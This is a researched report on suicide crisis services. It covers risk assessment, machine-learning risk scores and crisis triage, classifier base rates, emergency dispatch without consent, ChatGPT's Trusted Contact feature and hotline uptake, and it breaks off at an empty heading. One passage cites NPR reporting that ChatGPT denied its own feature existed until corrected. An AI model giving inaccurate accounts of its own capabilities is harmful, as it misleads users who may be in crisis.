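Counsellors may not always follow a rule, and supervisors can't review every conversation by hand. Imel, Pace and colleagues (2024) trained a model to do some of this checking, using 476 crisis calls in which people had labelled all 193,257 statements. The model's agreement with human raters on whether a call contained any risk assessment was 98% as high as the raters' agreement with one another. It was less reliable on individual statements. A service could use such a tool to measure how often its counsellors assess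 risk across all its conversations.

### Describing tonight and predicting next year

Sam asks what Dana is thinking now, what she has within reach, and what she means to do before morning. Predicting whether she will attempt suicide in the coming year is a different and much harder task. Judging imminent risk also involves some prediction, but only over a short period, and it depends mostly on what the person says they intend.

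It is hard to measure how well counsellors judge someone's present state, because the only check is usually another person's reading of the same transcript. Counsellors at SafeUT, a crisis text app staffed by clinical social workers, rated 85% of 5,992 conversations as lower risk and the rest as moderate risk, high risk or in need of an emergency referral. Researchers trained a language model on those ratings, and four people then reread the 65 test conversations where the model and the counsellor disagreed.

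The reviewers sided with the model in just over half of the most disputed conversations. They agreed with it 47% of the time when it had rated the risk lower than the counsellor had, and about 60% of the time when it had rated the risk higher. Counsellors' ratings are probably much better across all conversations than in this disputed set. Still, trained people can read the same words and disagree about how much danger the writer is in.

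To find what distinguishes the most dangerous conversations, Low and colleagues compared Crisis Text Line texters who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, means or timeframe with texters for whom the service had requested emergency help. Mentions of lethal means were the most informative feature, and the texter writing more than the counsellor was also among the strongest. Hopelessness was much less informative, which fits the Lifeline's view that suicidal desire alone is a weak sign of immediate danger.

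Sam's task is harder than the model's, because Low and colleagues left out everyone between those two groups. The model also learned to predict a staff decision, which is not the same as danger. Mentions of the police ranked fourth, possibly because the counsellor and texter were already discussing whether someone would come.

Even clinicians are poor at predicting suicide attempts over longer periods. In *Prediction of suicide attempts using clinician assessment, patient self-report*, a study of 1,818 patients, about 13% of those followed up had attempted suicide within a month and 22% within six months. The clinicians' assessment alone predicted these attempts little better than chance. A volunteer who has only a forty-minute text conversation to go on is unlikely to do better.

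People in crisis may judge their own risk better than counsellors do. In the follow-up study of callers, the strength of their intent to die at the end of the call was the only measure that independently predicted whether they were suicidal in the following weeks. Fewer than 3% of callers made an attempt in that time, so most of those counted as suicidal had thoughts of suicide but did not attempt it. Joiner and colleagues also cite research in which patients' ratings of their own risk sometimes outperformed clinicians' ratings, and suggest asking callers to rate theirs.

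### Risk scores

Machine learning models can combine hundreds of details from a medical record, which seemed to offer a way round the limits of human judgement, but most of their warnings are false alarms. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies, covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Depending on the outcome and the study design, the models identified 45% to 82% of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide, and correctly cleared 91% to 95% of those who did not. Of the people the models flagged, only 6% to 17% went on to harm themselves or die by suicide.

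Spittal and colleagues concluded that the models were no better than older risk scales, and too inaccurate for screening or for deciding whom to treat first. Their method somewhat favoured the models, because they used the best-fitting model when a study tested several and the longest period when it reported more than one. Scimex's *AI tools fall short in predicting suicide, study finds* (2025) reports that, of the people classed as high risk, 6% later died by suicide and fewer than 20% returned to health services after harming themselves.

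Much of the difficulty comes from how rare these events are. The review considers a hypothetical model, about as good as the best real ones, that flags people whose odds of the outcome are ten times the group's overall odds. Among people leaving hospital after self-harm, about 16% return within a year after harming themselves again, and 66% of the model's warnings of this would be right. About 2% of the same group die by suicide within a year, so 17% of its warnings of suicide would be right. In the general population, where one person in 10,000 dies by suicide in a year, 0.1% of those warnings would be right.

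English guidelines advise against using such scores to ration care. According to the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advised in 2022 that clinicians should not use risk tools to predict suicide or repeat self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home. They should instead ask what the person needs and how to keep them safe. NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* (2025) goes further and says that prediction tools and sorting people into low, medium and high risk "don't work". It notes that most people in contact with mental health services who die by suicide had been rated as low or no risk, a pattern called the "low-risk paradox".

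The paradox is a good reason not to turn away someone with a low score, but it is weaker evidence that scores are uninformative. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, 500 score as high-risk. If 2% of the high-risk group die and 0.2% of the others do, there are 10 deaths among the 500 and 19 among the remaining 9,500. About two-thirds of the deaths are in the low-risk group, even though each high-risk patient was ten times as likely to die.

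Seyedsalehi and Fazel argue in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention* that NICE's evidence review included very few studies and drew firmer conclusions than they supported. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025), a systematic review, found five models that performed well on new groups of patients, and many that nobody had validated. The critics have a point about the evidence, and a few carefully tested models may prove useful in particular clinics. But these models would do little for Sam, who has no medical record to enter. A low score also would not justify withholding help, because even a good model will give low scores to some people who later die.

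### Putting the queue in order

Crisis services have had more success using machine learning to decide whom to answer first. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023) report in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* that Crisis Text Line's ranking model cut the median wait for high-risk texters from eight minutes to three. A quarter of these texters had been waiting more than 35 minutes, and that threshold fell to 11 minutes.

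Swaminathan's team built a similar system for a company that provides mental health care online. Patients could message their clinicians at any time, and a message about suicide might sit unread among questions about appointments. The system first searched for words and phrases from a list written by experts. A statistical model then assessed the messages containing any of them and sent the likely crises to a team of specialists. People reviewed every message the model flagged and still read the rest as usual.

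In October 2022 the system processed 102,471 messages, about one in 180 of which was a real crisis. It caught 97.5% of the crises, and 66% of the messages it flagged were real crises. Some of the crises it missed used phrases that were not on the list, such as "tired of being alive". On a typical day, half of the crisis messages reached a specialist within 8 to 13 minutes, compared with an average of more than nine hours before. The difference is partly due to comparing a median with an average, which a few very long waits can raise, but it is too large for that to explain all of it. The team did not measure whether faster replies led to fewer suicide attempts.

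This works better than prediction because the model only has to identify what someone is saying now and move them up a queue in which everyone will get an answer. If it wrongly flags Dana, another texter waits slightly longer. She isn't refused care on the basis of a score if the model misses her, but she has to wait her turn, which could still be dangerous on a busy night.

A model could also help during the conversation. The model Low and colleagues tested was nearly as accurate when given three-quarters of a conversation as when given all of it, so it might alert a supervisor before the counsellor does. The SafeUT model missed 38% of the conversations counsellors rated as higher risk, so it would be safer to use it as a check on the counsellor's judgement than as a replacement for it.

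### The same classifier in front of a different public

A classifier that works well on a crisis platform may raise mostly false alarms where crises are rarer. In *Detecting and Explaining Crisis*, Kshirsagar, Morris and Bowman (2017) trained models on about 106,000 posts from Koko, an automated peer-support platform. Paid workers had labelled each post as crisis or not, with "crisis" covering self-harm, eating disorders and abuse as well as suicide. About 20% of the posts qualified, because people came to Koko when they were struggling.

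*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reports the accuracy of Koko's classifiers on a test set of more than 10,000 posts. The classifiers flagged 64% of crisis posts (a sensitivity of 0.64) and wrongly flagged 2% of other posts (a specificity of 0.98). Of all the posts they flagged, 90% were crises.

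That last figure depends on how common crises are. If p is the share of messages that are crises, then:

share of flags that are right = 0.64p ÷ (0.64p + 0.02(1 − p))

Now suppose the same classifier read messages from the general public, with crises making up 0.15% of them. This rate is an assumption, borrowed from OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT's weekly users. For 100,000 messages, the results would be:

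| | Koko's platform (20% crises) | General public (0.15% crises) |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis messages | 20,000 | 150 |
| Crisis messages flagged | 12,800 | 96 |
| Crisis messages missed | 7,200 | 54 |
| Other messages | 80,000 | 99,850 |
| Other messages wrongly flagged | 1,600 | 1,997 |
| Share of flags that are right | 89% | about 5% |

The classifier makes errors at the same rate in both columns. In the second, there are so many ordinary messages that 2% of them far outnumber the real crises. (The first column gives 89% instead of 90% because of rounding.)

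The example illustrates base rates and is not an estimate for any current system. Koko's classifier dates from 2017, and newer models may make far fewer errors. At a base rate of 0.15%, a classifier with the same sensitivity would have to wrongly flag fewer than one ordinary message in 1,000, instead of one in 50, for half of its flags to be right. Swaminathan's team partly addressed the problem with a word list, which raised the share of crises from about 0.5% of all messages to 5.4% of those that reached the model.

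Test results may not carry over exactly to real use. In a later trial of referral messages, Koko flagged 5.4% of the people who posted, but only 65.5% of those flagged agreed that they were in crisis. The rest were split about evenly between people who said the classifier was wrong and people who had been writing about someone else.

However, among people who said the classifier was wrong and replied to a follow-up hours later, 41% reported having used a crisis service. Some may have denied being in crisis because they feared what would happen if they admitted it.

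### Asking people who did not contact a crisis line

An AI assistant can ask someone directly about suicidal thoughts, a plan, means and timing, because these questions need only words. The evidence that asking does no harm comes from young people answering screening questions, and there is no obvious reason why the finding would depend on a human asking. But an assistant should not copy 988's rule of asking everyone. 988's reason is that the person has contacted a suicide prevention service, whereas most people who open an assistant want help with something like an email or a recipe. The assistant has to decide when to ask based on what they write, and a threshold that works on a crisis line could produce mostly false alarms. When the signs are uncertain, a gentle question is sensible because it would do little harm if the assistant is wrong.

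Neither Sam nor an assistant can check the answer. If Dana writes that she has no plan, she may have first typed something else and deleted it, perhaps because she feared the police, a fear some of Foster's participants described. Sam can ask a supervisor to read the conversation with him. An assistant usually has only the text, so it should treat "no" as information about what the person is willing to say, and keep paying attention to what they write next.

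## When do services stop relying on words and send someone?

Counsellors call emergency services when a person at imminent risk cannot or will not agree to anything else that would keep them safe, or has already begun an attempt. They do so on about 2% of phone calls to the US Lifeline and in just under 1% of Crisis Text Line's conversations. Services say these rescues save lives, but some of the people they hope to help say the threat of a rescue stops them from calling, or from telling the truth when they do. There is very little evidence about what happens to people after a rescue.

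### The steps before an emergency call

Suppose Dana had told Sam that she had a plan, had the means within reach and intended to act before morning. Sam would bring in his supervisor and keep texting. At this point, Crisis Text Line has volunteers try to agree on a safety plan with the texter. One of its examples is putting the means in another room. Dana could still fetch them, but she would have to get up and decide again. A short delay can matter because the danger may ease. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal* (Drapeau, 2024) cites research suggesting that suicide risk shifts from hour to hour and even minute to minute.

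Sam might also ask Dana to call her sister while he waits. If she refused every suggestion, his supervisor would decide whether to call 911. Crisis Text Line tells supervisors to call only if they have reason to believe the texter will otherwise go through with the plan.

The 988 Lifeline sets out a similar order in its safety policy, which binds every centre in the network. Counsellors must first try to involve the person in their own safety, then use the least invasive measure that would keep them safe. Sending emergency services without consent is a last resort, but the policy requires it if the person is still at imminent risk after the counsellor has tried everything else. A supervisor must be available at all hours, and staff must review every dispatch afterwards, ideally within 72 hours. The review form includes a question about whether staff "exhausted all other intervention options".

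One of those options is someone nearby. If a worried friend or relative contacts 988, the counsellor may ask them to remove any means of suicide, watch over the person until an appointment, or go with them to a hospital. Another option is a mobile crisis team, made up of mental health workers who travel to the person. NRI (2025), a research body that studies state mental health systems, describes one state where these teams went out to 21% of people in crisis and resolved 72% of those visits without more intensive care. Many areas have no such team, and the police often go instead.

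### How often words are enough

Crisis Text Line says it de-escalated 69% of texters at imminent risk during the conversation and requested emergency help for the others. In 2020 it reported a lower figure, 60%, and about 28 active rescues a day. Its report *Everybody Hurts 2020* (2020) records 26,300 calls to 911 in just over six years.

"De-escalated" is the service's own judgement at the end of the conversation. Some texters may have agreed to a plan just to stop the questions, and nobody checked the next morning whether they had kept to it. The figure does show that supervisors were usually satisfied with what a volunteer and a texter had worked out in writing.

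There is more detail about phone calls. For Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016), in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, 132 counsellors at eight centres filled in a form after each call from someone they thought was at imminent risk. They reported 491 such calls, and often took several steps on the same call:

| Step | Share of the 491 calls |
|---|---|
| Caller agreed to act to reduce the risk, for example by working on a safety plan | 44% |
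| Caller agreed to follow-up from the centre | 29% |
| Caller agreed to involve another person | 25% |
| Caller agreed to get rid of the means | 13% |
| Caller agreed to a visit from a mobile crisis team | 4% |
| Caller agreed to go to a hospital or clinic alone | 4% |
| Caller agreed to let someone take them to hospital | 3% |
| Caller agreed to emergency services | 19% |
| Counsellor sent emergency services without agreement | 25% |

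On 39% of the calls, the counsellor thought the risk had fallen far enough to make a rescue unnecessary. Crisis Text Line's figure is 69%, but the difference doesn't show that texting calms people better. Crisis Text Line counts texters as being at imminent risk only if they answer yes to all four of its questions, whereas the phone counsellors used their own understanding of the term. The calls also date from 2012.

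Drapeau, who works for the Lifeline's administrator, Vibrant Emotional Health, compiled a much larger count from centres that reported their figures between late 2019 and 2023. The centres sent emergency services on 2.0% of 1.97 million calls. Dispatches with the caller's agreement equalled 25.3% of the 66,209 calls at imminent risk, and dispatches without it equalled 24.8%. In a further 8.4%, responders could not find the person.

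These percentages are approximate. The centres reported rescues and imminent-risk calls separately, so some rescues may have come from calls that nobody had classed as imminent risk. Only a minority of centres took part by the end. Drapeau told CBS News that the numbers "may not be perfect", but that the vast majority of calls appeared not to involve emergency services.

The rate also varies widely between centres. In a 2007 sample of four centres, one sent emergency services on 0.5% of its calls and another on 8.5%. Some of that gap may reflect who was calling. But the Lifeline defines imminent risk partly by a "very short time frame" without saying how short, so two counsellors could make different decisions about the same caller, and whether police are sent may depend on which centre answers.

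### Choosing a centre and finding a person

A service can route a text to a centre in the right region without knowing where the texter is, but somebody needs an address to send an ambulance.

GAO reports that 988 now routes most calls by the phone's approximate location. When 988 routes texts the same way, Dana's message should reach a centre nearer to her, but the counsellor would still not know her street or flat number.

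If she would not give her address, her phone number would be the next best lead, because a 911 centre can ask the carrier where the phone is. A chat from a laptop doesn't come with a phone number, and the zip code the person typed may be wrong or invented. Youth helpline staff interviewed for *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People* could alert emergency services only if the young person had shared their details, and some staff were uneasy about calling the police at all.

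Phone services also fail to find some callers. If the centres in Drapeau's count recorded each dispatch once, about one in seven dispatches did not locate the caller. There is no equivalent figure for texts and chats, where the search often starts with less information.

### Sending help without consent

The Lifeline began to make its case for rescue without consent after research found that counsellors had done too little on some calls. Mishara's team listened in on US crisis lines in 2003 and 2004 and heard 33 calls with a suicide attempt already in progress. Counsellors sent emergency services on six of these calls, as far as the team could tell, and eight callers changed their minds. The other 19 calls ended with no sign that the danger had lessened. Partly because of these findings, the Lifeline wrote its first policy on imminent risk. The 988 Lifeline's *Policy for Helping Callers at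 Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2016) lists taking every action necessary to prevent a caller's death as its first core value.

Practice seems to have changed. In the 2012 study by Gould and colleagues, counsellors sent emergency services on 77% of calls with a suicide attempt in progress. The two studies used different centres and methods, and neither shows how many callers survived.

Sending help is easiest to defend when an attempt has begun, because the person may lose consciousness and then no conversation can help them. It is harder to defend when a counsellor is predicting an attempt, because even trained people disagree about how much danger someone is in. Drapeau's paper quotes a critic who wrote that the word "imminent" "casts a spell of certitude where none exists".

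*The Problem With 988*, by Leigh, Latty and colleagues, published by Trans Lifeline in 2024, makes the fullest case against sending emergency services without the caller's consent. Trans Lifeline, a peer-support line run by and for trans people, refuses to do this, as do some other grassroots lines. They cannot join the 988 network or receive its funding unless they give up that rule, so Trans Lifeline has a stake in the argument.

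Leigh and colleagues collected 210 survey responses and interviewed 26 people. Those who had experienced a rescue described police violence, forced medication, involuntary hospital stays, and physical and sexual assault. Some lost jobs or had stronger suicidal thoughts afterwards. One woman said she was still on the call when she heard sirens. She asked her partner whether he had called the police, and only then realised that the hotline had.

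Other interviewees explained how they avoided a rescue. One opened every call by denying being a danger to anyone, "even if I am actively suicidal", while trying to sound distressed enough that the counsellor would not hang up. If many callers do this, the threat of a rescue makes the risk assessment less accurate for the people it is meant to identify. Avoiding a rescue also takes up time in the call that should go to talking about what is wrong.

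Of the survey respondents, 75 said they were unlikely to contact a hotline again, and 66 of those said one reason was that they did not want to meet emergency responders. Half of the respondents were trans and almost three-quarters had a non-physical disability, so the sample does not represent callers in general. The survey is good evidence that these harms happen, but it can't reliably show how common they are.

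The report is less convincing when it argues that the 2% figure for dispatches is far too low. It relies on a 2022 survey of 21 states, in which crisis centres sent police on an average of 3.6% of calls, and on 17.3% in the state with the highest rate. That survey included centres outside the 988 network and averaged the states' rates without weighting them by number of calls, so 2% and 3.6% could both be correct.

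A more representative poll found that the fear is common. In April 2023, Pew and Ipsos asked 5,052 American adults about using 988. According to Drapeau, 41% were concerned that law enforcement would come, 40% that they would have to go to hospital, and 23% that they might end up in jail. People with these worries may still call, although some of Koko's users gave fear of the police as a reason for not calling.

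In its earlier policy, as Gould and colleagues summarise it, the Lifeline warned that rescues without consent can be traumatic and may deter people from seeking help again. The current version drops the term "active rescue", but Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America that the way the new policy works "is not that different".

#### What happens after a rescue

Nobody knows how many lives emergency interventions save or how many people they deter from seeking help, so the two cannot be compared. Centres must confirm that responders reached the person, but that does not show whether the person was taken to hospital, was hurt, or was alive a year later. The surveys of texters and callers leave out most of these people. Leigh and colleagues filed requests for federal records in July 2022 and June 2023. The agency's reply, in July 2024, contained nothing about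 emergency interventions.

A randomised trial of sending help would be very hard to justify. Researchers could instead use hospital and death records to compare similar callers at centres that send help often and centres that seldom do. Even that would miss people who never called because they feared the police. They don't appear in a service's data, while people whom an ambulance reached in time do.

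### What OpenAI has added to ChatGPT

AI companies have started building ways to reach someone other than the user. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (7 May 2026) announced a feature that lets an adult user name one other adult, such as a friend or relative, whom the company may alert. The contact has a week to accept the invitation, and either person can end the arrangement later.

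If Dana had set this up with her sister and then written to ChatGPT at one in the morning, four things would have to happen before her sister heard anything:

1. An automated system detects that Dana may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
2. ChatGPT tells Dana that it may notify her sister, and encourages her to get in touch first, with suggestions for how to begin.
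3. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the situation.
4. If they agree that the concern is serious, her sister gets an email, a text message or a notification in the app.

Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend* quotes the alert, which tells the contact that the user "may be going through a difficult time" and asks them to check in. The contact can open more details, which explain that the user discussed suicide and link to expert guidance, but can't see any of the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour.

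Even if an hour is quick for a company, it is slow for a person at imminent risk. The sister may also be asleep. When she reads the message, she will know less than a relative who has been speaking to a 988 counsellor, and nobody will be on the line to help her decide what to do. She may well call the police. Drapeau summarises a study of 172 calls to the Lifeline from people worried about someone at imminent risk. Someone contacted emergency services in 58% of cases, and the caller did so slightly more often than the counsellor.

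Trusted Contact solves part of the consent problem, because the user chooses the person in advance and can change their mind. A small precedent is a telephone line for people who use drugs, which lets callers name someone who can come instead of an ambulance. *Characteristics and Risk of Adverse Mental Health Events* reports 28 mental health emergencies on that line. Staff handled 18 by talking, and the other ten needed an ambulance crew or the named contact. Ten cases are too few to show whether the named contacts did as well as ambulance crews.

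OpenAI may also alert parents to signs of acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to theirs. The teenager does not choose who is told, which could be dangerous if a parent is the reason for the distress.

None of the steps in the May announcement involves OpenAI calling emergency services itself. In August 2025 the company said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. A month later it said it would make an exception and contact the authorities if a user under 18 was in imminent danger and it could not reach the parents. By contrast, the 988 Lifeline's *Safety Processes on Social Media* advises people who run online communities to call 911 if they believe a member is at imminent risk. But a moderator may see one such post a month, while OpenAI's estimates imply that about 7,000 ChatGPT users an hour show explicit signs of suicidal planning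 or intent. OpenAI's system would be wrong about some of them.

#### A feature that few users may know about

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature can help only if the user has named someone. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that the feature was hard to find in September, four months after its launch. The reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen it mentioned. A colleague who opened a new account was not told about it during set-up. When she asked, ChatGPT replied that she might be "thinking of another app", and acknowledged the feature only after being corrected.

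This was partly because she was using voice mode, where the feature did not yet work. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when someone typing seems to be in distress. The company also reported "good adoption" but gave no figures. NPR's test shows that a user can easily miss the feature, but it covered too few people to estimate how many have it.

It is better to ask users to name a friend before a crisis than during one. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that ideally every user would get this option before any emergency. In focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, people who had lived with suicidal thoughts asked for something similar that they could set up while thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, doubted that the option would reach people who have never told anyone about such thoughts.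 They often believe they are a burden, and a chatbot's prompt may not persuade them to name a friend.

### Small steps without a backstop

An AI assistant can ask Dana to put the means in another room, message her sister and write back in ten minutes. These requests need only words, and they are worth making even if she follows only one. But Crisis Text Line's 69% doesn't apply to an assistant, because the line's volunteers had a supervisor who could call 911 if the texter refused, and some texters may have agreed because they knew that. An assistant can't tell whether Dana has moved the means, and if she stops replying, it usually can't send anyone.

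To send help as crisis services do, an AI company would need reviewers on duty at every hour, a way to find users, and working relationships with emergency services wherever it operates. If it did send help, people who confide in a chatbot because it will not tell anyone could start to hide how bad things are, as some of Leigh's interviewees did on the phone. Those interviewees wanted hotlines to explain at the start of a conversation that a rescue was possible. ChatGPT's warning that it may notify a contact comes after the user has said something alarming. Explaining beforehand who might be told, and when, would let people decide what to share, though some would probably share less.

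## How many people use a hotline number they are shown?

Probably very few people who see a hotline number contact the hotline soon afterwards. In the studies that come closest to measuring this, the share ranges from 0% to 2.4%. But no study has followed people from seeing a number through to getting help, and some methods miss people who did call.

### Where people can drop out

Suppose Dana had written to an AI assistant instead of Crisis Text Line, and it had replied with the number 988. She would have to notice the number among everything else on the screen, tap or dial it, and, if someone answered, stay long enough to talk. Even then, the conversation might not help.

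Researchers usually measure those of these steps that leave a record. A search engine can count clicks on a notice but not calls that people dial by hand. A hotline can count the calls it answers but seldom knows where callers found the number. The last step has the most evidence. All nine studies of phone lines in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* found less suicidal distress after the call, but those studies didn't include people who saw the number and never called.

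### Notices on search pages

Search engines began showing helpline notices above the results of suicide-related searches in 2010. *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019) examined what people searched for next, using ten months of Bing searches from the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan, and logs from people who had agreed to share their searches through a browser toolbar.

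Of the people who clicked the notice, 38.6% later searched about suicide again, compared with 40.1% of those who did not click. This difference could easily be due to chance (P = .42). Both groups could have read the number, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of displaying the notice, although the paper's abstract presents it that way.

People can use the number in a notice without clicking on it. If Dana reads the number on her laptop and dials it on her phone, the search engine records her as having ignored the notice. If the call then calms her and she stops searching, she makes the group that did not click look better. The study could therefore find no difference between the groups even if the notice had helped many people.

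A second comparison is between a search engine that showed notices and one that did not. At the time, Google showed them in all four places, but Bing showed them only in the United States and the United Kingdom. In Hong Kong, 75% of Google users and 70% of Bing users searched about suicide again. In Taiwan, 76% of Google users and 80% of Bing users did. Neither difference was statistically significant. The two search engines may attract different people, and they return different pages.

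Later searches are a poor measure of whether the notices helped. Someone who stops searching may have found support or lost interest, and Cheng and Yom-Tov raise the possibility that some people stopped because they had harmed themselves. They conclude that the notices do no harm, that any benefit to search behaviour is small, and that search engines should keep showing them.

The search results on the page may matter more than the notice. People were more likely to search for suicide prevention information later if more of the results they saw discouraged suicide. The notice was not associated with those later searches, and neither was anything else the researchers tested.

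#### Counting calls instead of searches

Advertisers can track people a little further. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) describes a campaign that ran in the United States for 16 days in 2019. Anyone whose search resembled one of 28 suicide-related terms could see an advert leading to a simple page that linked to the national hotline.

Google showed the advert 16,505 times. People clicked it 664 times (4.0%) and made 101 calls to the hotline, which is 15% of clicks but only 0.6% of showings. Each call cost $13.57 in advertising. The data don't show whether a counsellor answered, or how many callers would have rung without the advert. The percentage of viewers who called may be higher than 0.6%, because one person could see the advert several times.

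Google's own banner with the hotline number probably appeared above the advert in many of these searches. If so, some people skipped the number at the top of the page and then clicked an advert to reach the same hotline. Onie and colleagues suggest that this may be "banner blindness", a habit of ignoring anything that looks like a banner. Still, they cite US reports that banners sometimes raised calls to the hotline by 10%, an increase that could easily go unnoticed in search logs.

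In a second campaign, in Australia in 2022, the advert led to a website with personal stories, calming activities and links to support. People who searched with explicitly suicidal phrases clicked the advert 3.5% of the time, compared with 5.1% for people who searched about things like loneliness or debt and 6.3% for people who were already looking for help. The people who seemed to be in most danger therefore clicked least often. Those who did click after an explicitly suicidal search were more likely to use the site than those from the loneliness and debt group, but there were only 118 such clicks.

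#### Could a referral make things worse?

Another analysis of Bing users raises the possibility that some referrals do harm. It followed 126,060 people who reached an online mental health questionnaire through the search engine. Those whose questionnaire came with a referral to in-person care later searched for ways to end their lives at a 73% higher rate (hazard ratio 1.73).

There are good reasons to doubt that the referral caused this. Nobody assigned people to questionnaires at random. Websites that refer people to a clinic may deal with more serious conditions, so their visitors may have been more unwell to begin with. Websites might also show the referral more prominently to people with worse scores. The researchers examined several kinds of referral and later search, which makes a chance result more likely. They called for large randomised trials.

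Telling someone that they need to see a professional could still do harm. If they then find that they can't afford one or must wait months, they may feel more hopeless than before. But the result concerns in-person care, and a crisis line is free and usually available the same night, so the result would be a weak reason to stop giving people the number.

### What people do when an app asks them directly

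ResourceBot, an automated tool inside a smartphone survey app, could ask people whether they intended to use the crisis resources it showed them, which a notice on a search page can't do. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 74 American adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week answered up to six short surveys a day for two weeks. If someone rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, ResourceBot sent them a prompt, at most once a day.

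People first confirmed in the prompt that they were having a hard time, then saw services they could call or text. They also chose a reason they would not use a crisis service and saw barrier reduction messages, which respond to that reason. If Dana chose "I can handle it on my own", she would see two short screens responding to that belief. An hour later, she would get another survey about whether she had used a service.

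ResourceBot sent 221 prompts to 36 people, who opened and submitted 192 of them (87%). When asked which kind of service they preferred, they chose texting 81 times and calling 19 times. They completed 165 of the follow-up surveys, and no one reported having used a crisis service in any of them.

Participants could give more than one reason:

| Reason for not using a service | Share of the 165 follow-up surveys |
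|---|---|
| Did not think it would help | 46% |
| Handled it on their own | 42% |
| Too much time or effort | 20% |
| Felt better without it | 15% |
| Another reason | 3% |

The low threshold explains part of this result. In a pilot, the threshold was intent above 3, and only two of 369 surveys triggered ResourceBot. The researchers then lowered the threshold so that more people would try it. Someone who rates their intent at 2 out of 10 may reasonably decide they do not need a hotline that evening.

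But the threshold can't be the whole explanation. Of the 181 prompts the team could match to a rating, 89 followed a high rating. People with high ratings were no keener on the services than people with lower ones, and most often said they were not likely to use them.

These participants were also hard to persuade. Before the study began, 49 of the 74 gave "they would not help" as a reason for not using crisis lines. The 25 who had called one before rated its helpfulness at 1.1 out of 5 on average. In the phone study by Gould and colleagues, 98% of callers said the call had helped. The two samples differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that satisfied callers do not represent everyone who has tried a hotline. Some people may believe a hotline won't help because of their own experience, and a short message is unlikely to change that.

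The result is also less precise than a zero suggests, because only 35 people ever responded to a prompt. Even if 1 in 20 such people went on to contact a service, there would be about a one in six chance that none of the 35 did. The follow-up came after an hour, so it missed anyone who contacted a service later. A separate survey each evening did record one call to a crisis line, one visit to group therapy, and one use of a service that the person could not remember.

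The study also shows that clicks can be misleading. Participants could open a list of crisis services in the app at any time. They selected a service from it 199 times to read more, mostly Crisis Text Line or the national Lifeline. If the researchers had counted only those selections, they might have concluded that the list was a success.

#### A mental health chatbot's figures

Wysa's *AI Detects 82% of Mental Health App Users in Crisis* (2024) reports on everyday use of the company's mental health support chatbot by 19,000 people in 99 countries. Within a year, 5.2% of them had a crisis on the app. The app gave these users local helplines, encouraged them to make contact, and later checked whether they had. Only 2.4% chose to call.

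If both percentages refer to people, that is about 24 callers out of nearly 1,000 users in crisis. The figure counts users who decided to call, and Wysa does not report whether anyone answered. These users had chosen an app for managing their feelings on their own, so they may be less inclined than other people in distress to call a stranger.

Many more of them used help inside the app. About 49% opened a safety plan and 47% tried a grounding exercise, such as slow breathing. Wysa sells this kind of support, so it has an interest in showing that people prefer it to helplines. The company did not report whether the people who used those features became safer. Still, the pattern is plausible, because a breathing exercise is much easier for a frightened person than a phone call.

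### When a number reaches millions of people

Low rates can still add up to many calls. In April 2017 the American rapper Logic released a song named after the Lifeline's phone number at the time, about a man who calls the line wanting to die and comes to want to live. In *Association of Logic's hip hop song "1-800-273-8255"*, Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2021) examined whether calls and suicides changed while the song was getting the most attention.

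They used Twitter posts to find those periods: the three days after the release, the 28 days after Logic performed the song at the MTV Video Music Awards, and the three days after the Grammy Awards. They modelled daily calls and suicides from 2010 until just before the release, and used the model to estimate what would have happened without the song. They also adjusted for other events that might have affected the figures, including celebrity suicides and a television series about a teenager's suicide.

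Over the 34 days, the Lifeline received 9,915 more calls than expected, an increase of 6.9%. There were 245 fewer suicides than expected, a fall of 5.5%, although the plausible range was 36 to 453 fewer.

There is fairly strong evidence that calls rose after all three events. The largest rise followed the MTV performance, which also drew attention for the longest time. But 5.4 million people watched that awards show, so there was fewer than one extra call for every 500 viewers. Most viewers were not suicidal and had no reason to call.

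The evidence about deaths is weaker. None of the three periods alone had a statistically significant fall in suicides. When the researchers added two smaller bursts of attention, the overall association with suicides was no longer significant, but the association with calls remained. They could not tell whether the people who called, or those who might otherwise have died, had heard the song.

The extra calls alone are also unlikely to have prevented 245 deaths, or one for every 40 calls. Only about one in 30 Lifeline calls in Drapeau's count involved imminent risk, so most callers at imminent risk would have had to die without the call. Either the estimate is too high or the song also helped in other ways. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues suggest that it may have led some listeners to turn to their families or other people, as the man in its video does.

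People may also call a hotline more often if its number is easier to remember. Scientific American reports that calls to the national line more than doubled after it switched from ten digits to 988. Publicity and new funding came with the change, so the shorter number can't account for the whole increase.

Most people who might benefit from 988 have still never tried it. Purtle, Mauri and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Use of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* that 2.4% of the US population had contacted it by the end of 2024, according to *988 Contacted More Than 16 Million Times*. Most people have not needed the line, but in a national survey cited by Coppersmith and colleagues, only 23 of 388 people in serious distress had used it.

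### Does anyone answer?

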